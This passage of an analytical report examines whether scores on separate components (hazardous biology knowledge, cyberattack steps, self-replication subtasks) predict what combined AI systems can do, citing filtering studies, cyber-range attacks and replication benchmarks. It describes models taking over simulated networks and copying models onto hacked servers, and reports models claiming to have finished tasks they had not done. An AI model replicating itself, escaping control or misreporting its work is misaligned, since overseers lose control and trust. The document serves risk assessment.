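These were weak models, however. Even the unfiltered one scored only 53% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, lower than any model that Shanghai AI Lab tested. The experiment shows that a small model can be trained without this knowledge and still do about as well at common sense, reading and general exams, but it doesn't show that the same is true of a model capable enough to be dangerous.

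### Putting the knowledge back by training

An attacker who has the weights can try to restore what the filter removed. To simulate this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on two passes through WMDP's collection of papers on hazardous topics. The two passes totaled 305 million tokens over about 10,000 training steps and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this training for the whole run, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted.

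Those earlier safeguards act on a model that already has the knowledge. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training, even on harmless Wikipedia text, quickly undid it, whereas the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This fits with OpenAI's biology variant of gpt-oss, which improved largely because OpenAI removed its refusals. That model already had the knowledge for an attacker to uncover, while a filtered model would have to be taught most of it.

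Teaching a filtered model the missing biology may not be very hard for someone with the right text. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.1% of each model's earlier training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more, and they expect good data to be the main constraint. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. But a developer who had kept the discarded documents could use them to train a biology specialist from the filtered base model.

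### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train a filtered model to give it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous topics, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave some protection against both training and prompting. But no combination of defences held up when the team first trained the model on the missing material and then also supplied the abstract.

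This matters when a system joins a capable model to a source of knowledge. In the earlier example of a task with three necessary components, a filtered model with a 0.9 chance of success on troubleshooting and on planning but only 0.1 on knowledge would complete the task 8.1% of the time. If a source raised the knowledge component to 0.9, the rate would rise to 72.9%. The source could be a search engine, a folder of papers or, with orchestration, a biology specialist that answers questions. An assessor who tested the filtered model without a source would measure 8.1% and might give it a low rating.

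O'Brien and colleagues counter that a person with a search tool could use it directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable when the person only wants a fact, but less convincing when they also lack the skill to use the fact. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues all had internet access, and very few completed the three core tasks.

A better reason for caution is that the test with abstracts was very easy. The prompt always included the passage containing the answer. Someone doing real work has to decide what to look up, combine several sources and notice when one of them is wrong or irrelevant. The filtered model scored 72.9% without having to do any of this, and a model that knows little biology might do it badly.

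### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter removes a whole page because of a few sentences, and it can miss a few relevant sentences on a page about something else. Together, the missed sentences can teach a model some of what the filter was meant to keep out. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English pages that quoted a little of it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the closely related field of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. One version of the method left the marked tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced each marked token with a blank placeholder.

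The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering was equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology and held steady in subjects outside biology and medicine.

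Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter missed, or from a few examples a search tool retrieved.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model could, although they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the model trained with blanks declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. That is useful for safety, but a model that can recognise questions it should decline could probably also learn to pass them to a specialist, which Rathi and Radford didn't test.

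### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Another method lets the model learn biology but controls where in the network the knowledge goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the team switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

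At any given level of performance on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. The method required about 5% more compute. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn the biology, the same as a model trained with a strict filter. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed 13 million.

The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, which suggests that the division doesn't come only from the researchers' labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, confined the Spanish to reserved weights, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved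 weights anyway. Less of it leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

Biology is harder to separate from other subjects than Spanish is. Simply leaving the biology articles out of training made the Wikipedia model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Rathi and Radford probably saw the same effect when removing medicine caused a small loss in biology. Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for tests such as WMDP to be informative. They also expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

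One training run of this kind produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users, such as medical researchers, and the reduced version to everyone else. An assessor could correctly rate the two versions differently, but the lower rating would no longer apply once someone restored the missing weights. Those weights would work because they were trained with the rest of the network. This doesn't show whether a separately trained biology component would also work.

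### Troubleshooting and planning are harder to filter

For all these methods, someone must identify the text that teaches the unwanted ability. That is feasible for virology because it has its own journals and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

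Like those tendencies, troubleshooting is probably learned from text on many subjects. A model can learn to trace faults by training on bug reports, repair manuals and worked maths problems that contain no virology. Examples of planning are at least as widespread. Filtering out all of this text would make a general model much less useful. The comparison between Qwen2.5 and QwQ supports this view of troubleshooting, since general reasoning training improved troubleshooting far more than knowledge.

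Rathi and Radford describe a similar gap in their method. Their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while an ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Judging by the results, these sets overlap a lot, but a passage can improve a model's medical skill without mentioning medicine.

None of the three experiments measured troubleshooting or planning. The largest models were not trained as chatbots or agents, and the others were even smaller. Troubleshooting in biology may therefore need knowledge that a model absorbs over a long period of training, just as an experienced virologist notices problems that a newcomer with the same textbook misses.

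Someone could check this by training two much larger models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and giving both a protocol test with and without the relevant papers. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered one when given the papers, knowledge would be a part that a developer could add after training. If it still lagged well behind, its low rating would be more informative, because a search engine or a folder of papers couldn't fully replace the missing training.

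## Network attacks: single steps, planning and the whole operation

None of the filtering experiments tested planning, and a laboratory trial takes too long to rerun with one component missing. Network attacks are easier to study this way because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network from beginning to end, then change one part of the attacking system and try again. They have measured single skills and whole operations in the same models, and in a few experiments they have tried to separate planning an attack from carrying it out.

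### Dividing an operation into stages

Security specialists often describe an attack as a chain of seven stages, a scheme associated with the defence company Lockheed Martin. The chain begins with gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) and preparing the tools (weaponization). It ends with the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to look for the stages where AI would matter most. They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that take at least 10% of the resources the whole attack requires. They reasoned that stages requiring many resources have kept complex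 attacks out of reach of all but well-funded groups, so AI that greatly reduces those requirements is more worrying than AI that helps with a stage most attackers can already manage.

Ten of Google's security experts went through 13 major attacks from 2010 onward and estimated how much work each stage would take a typical Google specialist without AI. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. These figures are rough because only one or two experts assessed each attack.

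The resources needed for each stage of an attack add up, so if AI reduced those for weaponization to zero, the average attack in the survey would still take about 64% of its original resources, and a skilled team would still have to do the rest. But a model working alone has to succeed at every stage, and its chances of success multiply, as in the earlier three-component example. If it is excellent at weaponization but can't do a later stage, it will never finish, even if that stage takes few resources. The bottleneck analysis is therefore a better guide to how much labour a model would save an expert than to whether the model could carry out an attack by itself.

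Rodriguez and colleagues then used 50 unpublished tests from Pattern Labs, a testing company, to measure the skills the bottlenecks require. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a long-outdated model, solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

The team suspects that the model did better at avoiding detection partly because those tests needed fewer long sequences of exactly worded commands. Its common failures were also general. It made small errors in its commands, fell back on generic strategies, or kept trying slight variations on something that had already failed. Some of the difference between two skill scores may therefore come from how much sustained, accurate work each test demanded, rather than from separate skills. Planning isn't one of the seven stages, although some of the 50 tests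 require a model to combine several skills in a simulated network.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely let a model attempt a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, which represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 sequential steps, from the first look around the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

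In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so it might have finished more often with a higher one.

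OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close soon afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in two of ten attempts. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, a rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

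Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed the test because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial part. An assessor couldn't have used that failure to judge how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. They are also short compared with real operations. *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring method from Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, notes that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months.

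### Steps completed and attacks completed

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, so assessors had only step counts to work with. An average of 16 steps out of 32 could mean that every attempt stops halfway, which gives a completion rate of zero, or that half the attempts finish and the rest fail at the first step, which gives a rate of 50%. To predict the completion rate from the average, an assessor has to make an assumption about where attempts fail.

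The simplest assumption is that a model has the same chance p of getting past each step and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Then:

chance of finishing = p³²

average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

An average of 16 steps gives a p of about 0.953 and a 22% chance of finishing, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts, but it finished none. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps gives a p of about 0.976 and a 46% chance of finishing, so it should have finished four or five of ten, but it finished three. Both shortfalls are small enough to be chance, but they would also be expected if some later steps are much harder than the early ones.

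The attempts were also uneven, which the average doesn't show. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in April, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. In most attempts, then, the new model got only a little further than Opus 4.6 typically did, but in the other three it took over the whole network.

Small improvements on single steps can greatly increase the chance of completing a chain this long. If every step is equally likely to succeed, finishing three times in ten requires a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing six times in ten requires 98.4%. An assessor who tested the steps separately could easily miss this difference of about two percentage points, or mistake it for noise, although it would double the number of complete attacks.

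### Scores on single skills

The other scores an assessor might use come from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute describes even its expert-level challenges as tests of specific skills in isolation. Mythos Preview solved 73% of these expert-level challenges in April. The institute also times human experts on a set of narrow tasks. The newer version of the model solved the six longest, which each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, but it failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts.

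Narrow tasks that a model always solves can't show how much it has improved, or how its reliability would fall on longer work. Narrow tasks also rank the strongest models differently from the cyber range. GPT-5.5 outscored Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, Axios reports, but finished The Last Ones slightly less often, in two of ten attempts compared with three of ten. A gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference.

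Better evidence comes from two models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares each with closed models on 70 narrow tasks and on The Last Ones:

| Open model | Performs like, on narrow tasks | Performs like, on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

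Both open models do worse when the test covers a whole operation instead of single skills. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, so an assessor who had only those scores would have expected it to match Opus 4.6 on the range too. The institute found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

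Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap with different tests. On bounded tasks, GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three models did better on Irregular's set of multi-stage scenarios, where GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage but never solved a whole scenario. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's techniques were sophisticated enough, but that it lacks sustained execution over long chains of dependent steps.

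The AI Security Institute is more cautious about the cause. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill needed for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. The record of completed steps looks the same in both cases. Testers could distinguish between them by completing the next step for the model and letting it continue. If it then completed another ten steps, a missing skill would be the more likely explanation.

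Scores on single tasks would have made both open models look more capable of a whole attack than they were. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the multi-stage scenarios, concludes instead that tests of individual tasks underestimate the operational risk. It observes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence, and that these tests hide such failures. But a test that hides a model's failures should normally make the model look more dangerous than it is. The tests would underestimate the risk only if something else supplied the missing sequencing.

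### Letting the model plan and a program execute

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied part of what the models lack by putting a layer of software between the model and the network it was attacking. The model chooses from five large tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it, and ordinary programs turn each choice into detailed commands. The layer also records what the attack has discovered, so the model can look it up instead of searching thousands of lines of output.

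The system was tested on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. An attack succeeded if any attempt captured at least one important machine or set of data. Using the layer, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. When it had to issue all the commands itself, with a prompt that a security expert had helped to write, it succeeded on three.

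The definition of success is generous, because an attempt can succeed without capturing every important target. With the layer, Sonnet 4 was fairly reliable, succeeding in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it captured every important target on only nine, even when the five attempts are combined. Without the layer, the model never captured more than 24% of the important targets on any network.

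Singer and colleagues then changed parts of the system, using smaller sets of networks to limit the cost:

| Who plans and who executes | Networks with a success |
|---|---|
| Model plans and issues every command | 3 of 40 |
| Model plans with large tasks, programs execute | 37 of 40 |
| Model plans with small ready-made actions, programs execute | 0 of 10 |
| Model plans with large tasks, models execute all of them | 0 of 3 |

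The first two rows suggest that the model could already plan an attack and only lacked the ability to execute it. The last row supports this. The system failed on every network when models replaced all five programs. Replacing some of the programs one at a time hurt performance much less, and the attack succeeded on all three networks when a model replaced only the program that moves between machines. Multiplying the success rates for each task would produce a pattern like this. If a model managed each kind of task 60% of the time, giving it one of the five would leave a 60% chance of success, and giving it all five would leave 8%. However, the models had only ten interactions for each task and might have done better with more.

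The third row doesn't fit so well. In that version the model chose among 19 smaller actions that programs carried out for it, so it didn't have to write the commands correctly. It could still consult the record of the network. Yet none of the ten models the team tried succeeded on any of the ten networks. The models were evidently also bad at combining small actions into a long attack, even when the actions themselves worked.

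The logs of the unaided attacks support this. Between 47% and 90% of the models' actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. This was a failure of planning, and the layer reduced it by limiting the models to five kinds of task. One of the layer's services could also recommend what to do next. The layer therefore did some of the planning as well as the execution, so the 37 successes don't show that the models could plan a whole attack unaided.

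It may not be possible to draw a fixed line between planning and execution. Scanning a network is a single decision for a model that has a program to do it, but a model that has to type the commands needs a plan for the scan. Where planning stops and execution begins depends on how large the system's builder makes the ready-made tasks. An assessor who learns that a specialist is "good at planning" would also need to know the size of the tasks it can plan with.

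The model contributed something that software alone could not. Caldera, an attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and several fixed methods for choosing among them, made almost no progress on the ten networks where the team tried it. But the model didn't have to be strong. With the layer, each of ten models, including small, inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on six to nine of ten networks.

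This is close to what people fear from combining low-rated parts. An assessor who tested a small model alone on these networks would have correctly rated it low, but that rating would have been badly wrong for the same model with the layer attached. Neither the layer nor the models had been trained as specialists in one component, so the experiment is evidence about orchestration, not about merging weights. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind, so the layer would need additions before it could threaten real networks. The attacks used only known vulnerabilities, and the networks had no active defences.

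### The layer matters less as models improve

A layer that compensates for a weakness should become less useful as the weakness disappears. Anthropic later compared two generations of its models on one of these simulated attacks. Without the layer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped during the first phase, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only standard security tools, got past that point in about two minutes. The newer model could also complete attacks on a minority of the test networks without the layer.

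Sonnet 4.5 was still far from reliable. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, after tests with Carnegie Mellon, saw a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. Mythos Preview later carried out complete attacks on The Last Ones, so the gap has narrowed.

Different models can also share an operation without a layer to coordinate them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND describes one model building on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The first model had weakened the target, so the second didn't need the skills for the earlier part. Testing the second model only on untouched systems would have underestimated what it could do in practice.

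### Written procedures that added little

Supplying a missing component doesn't always help. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) looked at written instructions that a model reads before or during its work, which developers now package as "skills" that an agent can load when it needs them. On SkillsBench, a set of 84 tasks in 11 fields, skills raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, and skills made the results worse on 16 of the tasks.

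Chacko and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges. The model always had the same security tools but got one of four amounts of written guidance. It attempted every challenge three times with each amount, which makes 180 attempts in all:

| Written guidance | Attempts that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 77.8% | 20.1 minutes |
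| Lessons from earlier attempts | 82.2% | 19.1 minutes |
| Structured procedures and templates | 84.4% | 18.5 minutes |
| Both, with further notes on using them | 86.7% | 17.1 minutes |

The fullest guidance was about 36,000 tokens, roughly 61 times as long as the minimal version. It raised the success rate by 8.9 points, which isn't statistically significant (95% interval −6.8 to +24.6).

Chacko and colleagues propose the "feedback-bandwidth hypothesis" to explain the small gain. The tools in this experiment responded quickly and consistently, in a fixed format. When the model tried something that didn't work, it got feedback within seconds and could correct itself. Written procedures mostly help a model avoid or correct mistakes, so they add little when feedback from the tools already does that. In healthcare tasks, a model may get no useful feedback after a mistake, and good instructions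 then help much more.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because the tools never changed. To test it, researchers would have to run the same challenges with good and poor feedback, each with and without the written procedures, and see whether the procedures help more when the feedback is poor. Chacko and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

They also acknowledge that the challenges may have been too easy. The model failed ten of its 45 attempts with almost no guidance and six with the fullest guidance. That is 40% fewer failures, a considerable benefit if the difference is real. The interval also includes the SkillsBench average of 16.2 points, so written procedures could be about as useful here as they are elsewhere. The experiment was too small to show that they are useless here.

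On one challenge, extra guidance may have hurt the model. It failed all three attempts with almost no guidance and succeeded in two of three with the structured procedures. With the fullest guidance, which added further lessons to the same procedures, it succeeded only once. The added lessons had steered it toward a technique that didn't suit the problem. Three attempts are too few to rely on, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system with more knowledge must be at least as capable.

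### How one component changes the value of another

Chacko and colleagues conclude that the value of each component in such a system depends on the others. The other components can raise or lower that value, and it matters to an assessor which they do.

Two components are complements if each is worth more when the other is good, as in the multiplication used so far. Suppose an attack needs planning and execution, and planning improves from 0.1 to 0.9. If execution is at 0.1, the chance of success rises by 8 points, from 1% to 9%. If execution is at 0.9, the chance of success rises by 72 points, from 9% to 81%. A test with poor execution would therefore make the better planner look almost worthless.

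Two components are substitutes if each does a job that the other could do. Suppose that good feedback would rescue a model from a mistake with probability f and that written guidance would independently prevent it with probability w. The model then avoids the mistake with probability

1 − (1 − f) × (1 − w)

and adding the guidance is worth w × (1 − f). If w is 0.5 and the tools give no useful feedback, the guidance is worth 50 points. If feedback alone would catch 80% of such mistakes, the guidance is worth only 10. This is the situation that Chacko and colleagues think they have found.

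The Incalmo experiments give more direct evidence of dependence, because Singer and colleagues removed different parts of the layer. When models could plan with the five large tasks, access to the record of the network and the related advice helped them succeed on one to five more of the ten networks, depending on the model. When they had only the 19 small actions, they succeeded on none, even with that access. An assessor who tested the record-keeping software with only the small actions would have concluded that it contributed nothing.

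A specialist's contribution also depends on the rest of the system. A planning specialist that adds nothing to a system with poor tools could add a great deal to one with good tools. A specialist in written security procedures could be valuable to a model that can't see the results of its actions, but nearly useless to one whose tools already catch its mistakes. An assessor therefore can't measure a specialist's contribution once and add it to a total. The assessor has to run the combined system with and without the specialist, using the components it will actually work with.

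## Self-replication: the parts of autonomous action and the planning that joins them

Autonomy is the third hazard that developers test for. One form of it is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Researchers published scores for the components of self-replication about a year before anyone published a test in which a model had to break into a computer and then set up a working copy of a model there. We can therefore check what an assessor could have learned from the early scores.

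### How RepliBench divides the task

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is a set of tests for self-replication. It adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. The engineer writes the failure at the top of a diagram, lists below it the events that would have to happen first, and then breaks those events down in the same way until they are simple enough to study.

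The institute divided successful self-replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine while staying out of human control. It then divided these into smaller parts until it could test each one, which produced 20 families of tasks. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. One family involves opening an account with a company that rents out computers, and another involves making a copy that can make a further copy.

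The institute concludes from the scores that a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate itself, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate, because the tests never require it to do them in sequence.

Even the conclusion about failure holds only if the tree includes every route. A model that can't pass the identity check for a bank account might not need money if it can break into someone else's computer. A model whose weights are public doesn't have to get past anyone's security to copy them. The institute accordingly limits its claim to "the model we are considering".

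### Scores on the components

The best of the seven models the institute tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine counting only the hardest variants. The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable computer. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at the identity check. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

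These scores are generous because a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt has a 50% chance of getting credit. If it had to complete four such tasks in a row, its chance of success would be about 1 in 50,000 with one attempt at each task, and about 6% with ten. Which figure is more realistic depends largely on whether a failed attempt would alert anyone.

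Some of the failures may also have come from unwillingness. Models sometimes refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or claimed to have finished when they had done nothing.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests are also simplified versions of those actions.

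A model that averages 60% across the four capabilities may be less likely to complete all four if its scores are uneven. If successes are independent, a model that succeeds 60% of the time at each capability would complete all four 13% of the time. With success rates of 90% at two capabilities and 30% at the other two, it would do so only 7% of the time. The leading models' actual scores were similarly uneven, highest for obtaining money and computing power and lowest for installing copies and keeping access.

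### Joining some of the parts

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined two of the stages in one task. The researchers told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed an open model instead.

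Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, finished the whole task in 2 of 36 runs, excluding refusals. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, finished it in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished it in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Opus 4, had been the best performer on RepliBench. Its good component scores did not mean that models could already do the whole task in mid-2025, but by the following February some could.

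The open models show more clearly where attempts failed:

| Open model | Took control of the server | Installed a working copy | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% | 57% |

The larger Qwen3.6 model was better at breaking in, but the smaller one finished more than twice as often. An assessor who had tested only the break-in would have ranked them the wrong way round. (The samples are small, 31 and 48 runs, so some of this may be luck.)

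The largest Qwen model's biggest drop in successful runs came between breaking in and copying, when it had to start a second agent and hand it the job of copying. It took control of the server in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent found the model's files in only 12, and nine of those ended with a working copy. This looks like a failure of integration, which separate tests of breaking in and copying would have missed. The Claude and GPT models worked as single agents with no handoff, so their higher scores may partly reflect an easier setup.

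The whole task was also much easier than real self-replication, because each server had one simple vulnerability and no defences, and the models didn't have to earn money, avoid detection or keep access for long. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also doubted that anyone could move files this large through a company's network unnoticed.

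In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of replication on cheap internet-connected devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when putting them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, these tests left out some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

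GLM-5.2 is the same model that stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step attack on the cyber range. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which falls in Anthropic's "small" group, finished Palisade's task in a third of its attempts. Whether a model can "put the steps together" evidently depends on how many steps there are and how hard they are, so it isn't a skill that a model simply has or lacks.

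### How errors compound

The calculation for the 32-step attack applies to a task of any length in which a single mistake means failure. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so a model that is 99% reliable on each step completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

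number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% reliability the answer is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693, or ten times as many.

The formula leaves out repair, which is what a competent person does all day. Suppose the model notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do any damage. The chance of finishing becomes

[1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)]ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task 61% of the time if it repairs half its mistakes, and 90% of the time if it repairs 90% of them. A developer can therefore improve performance on long tasks by training the model to make fewer mistakes or to catch more of them. Catching mistakes may require knowledge of the subject, so a planner's success rate could differ greatly between subjects.

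### Execution with the plan and knowledge supplied

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying them out, and knowledge as information about the steps and how to combine them. They built a task that requires only execution. The model gets a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers give it one word, and it has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge.

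Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance of getting that far without a mistake, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models performed better with a long record but were still sensitive to the errors in it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

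Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps while getting the right total at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, which didn't reason first, managed no more than six. These are 2025 models, so the differences between them matter less now than how much reasoning helped.

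A model can have the plan and the knowledge and still fail because it executes them unreliably. A developer can improve execution without teaching the model anything about a hazardous subject, so a specialist trained to work reliably over long tasks would look harmless in a biology or cyber test.

However, the task is artificial. There is always only one right next step, and the model never has to decide that the plan is wrong. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. They also counted any mistake as a failure, even if the model later corrected it. When they told models to recheck the total on every turn, the results were mixed, and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking, even though the arithmetic was simple addition.

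### Can planning be trained once and used anywhere?

Some evidence suggests that a developer could train planning on harmless work and apply it to any subject. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) tested this with problems written in PDDL, a formal language that lists the available actions, what each requires and what each changes. A conventional planning program searched for the solution, while a trained model selected which of several agents should repair the problem's description next. The model was trained on seven subjects. Its success rate on four new ones was within about five to eight percentage points of its rate on the original seven, with the largest drop where the vocabulary was unfamiliar.

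*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports another transfer between subjects. But office work and programming both involve files and software on a computer, so they are more alike than programming and laboratory virology.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, got the opposite result. They trained a small model on 40,000 problems from ten subjects, each with a worked plan. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those subjects and for none of the 500 problems in two other subjects. Performance also dropped sharply when the team replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols or removed some of the formatting from the plans. Reinforcement learning, using a program that checked whether each plan worked, didn't help the model with unfamiliar subjects.

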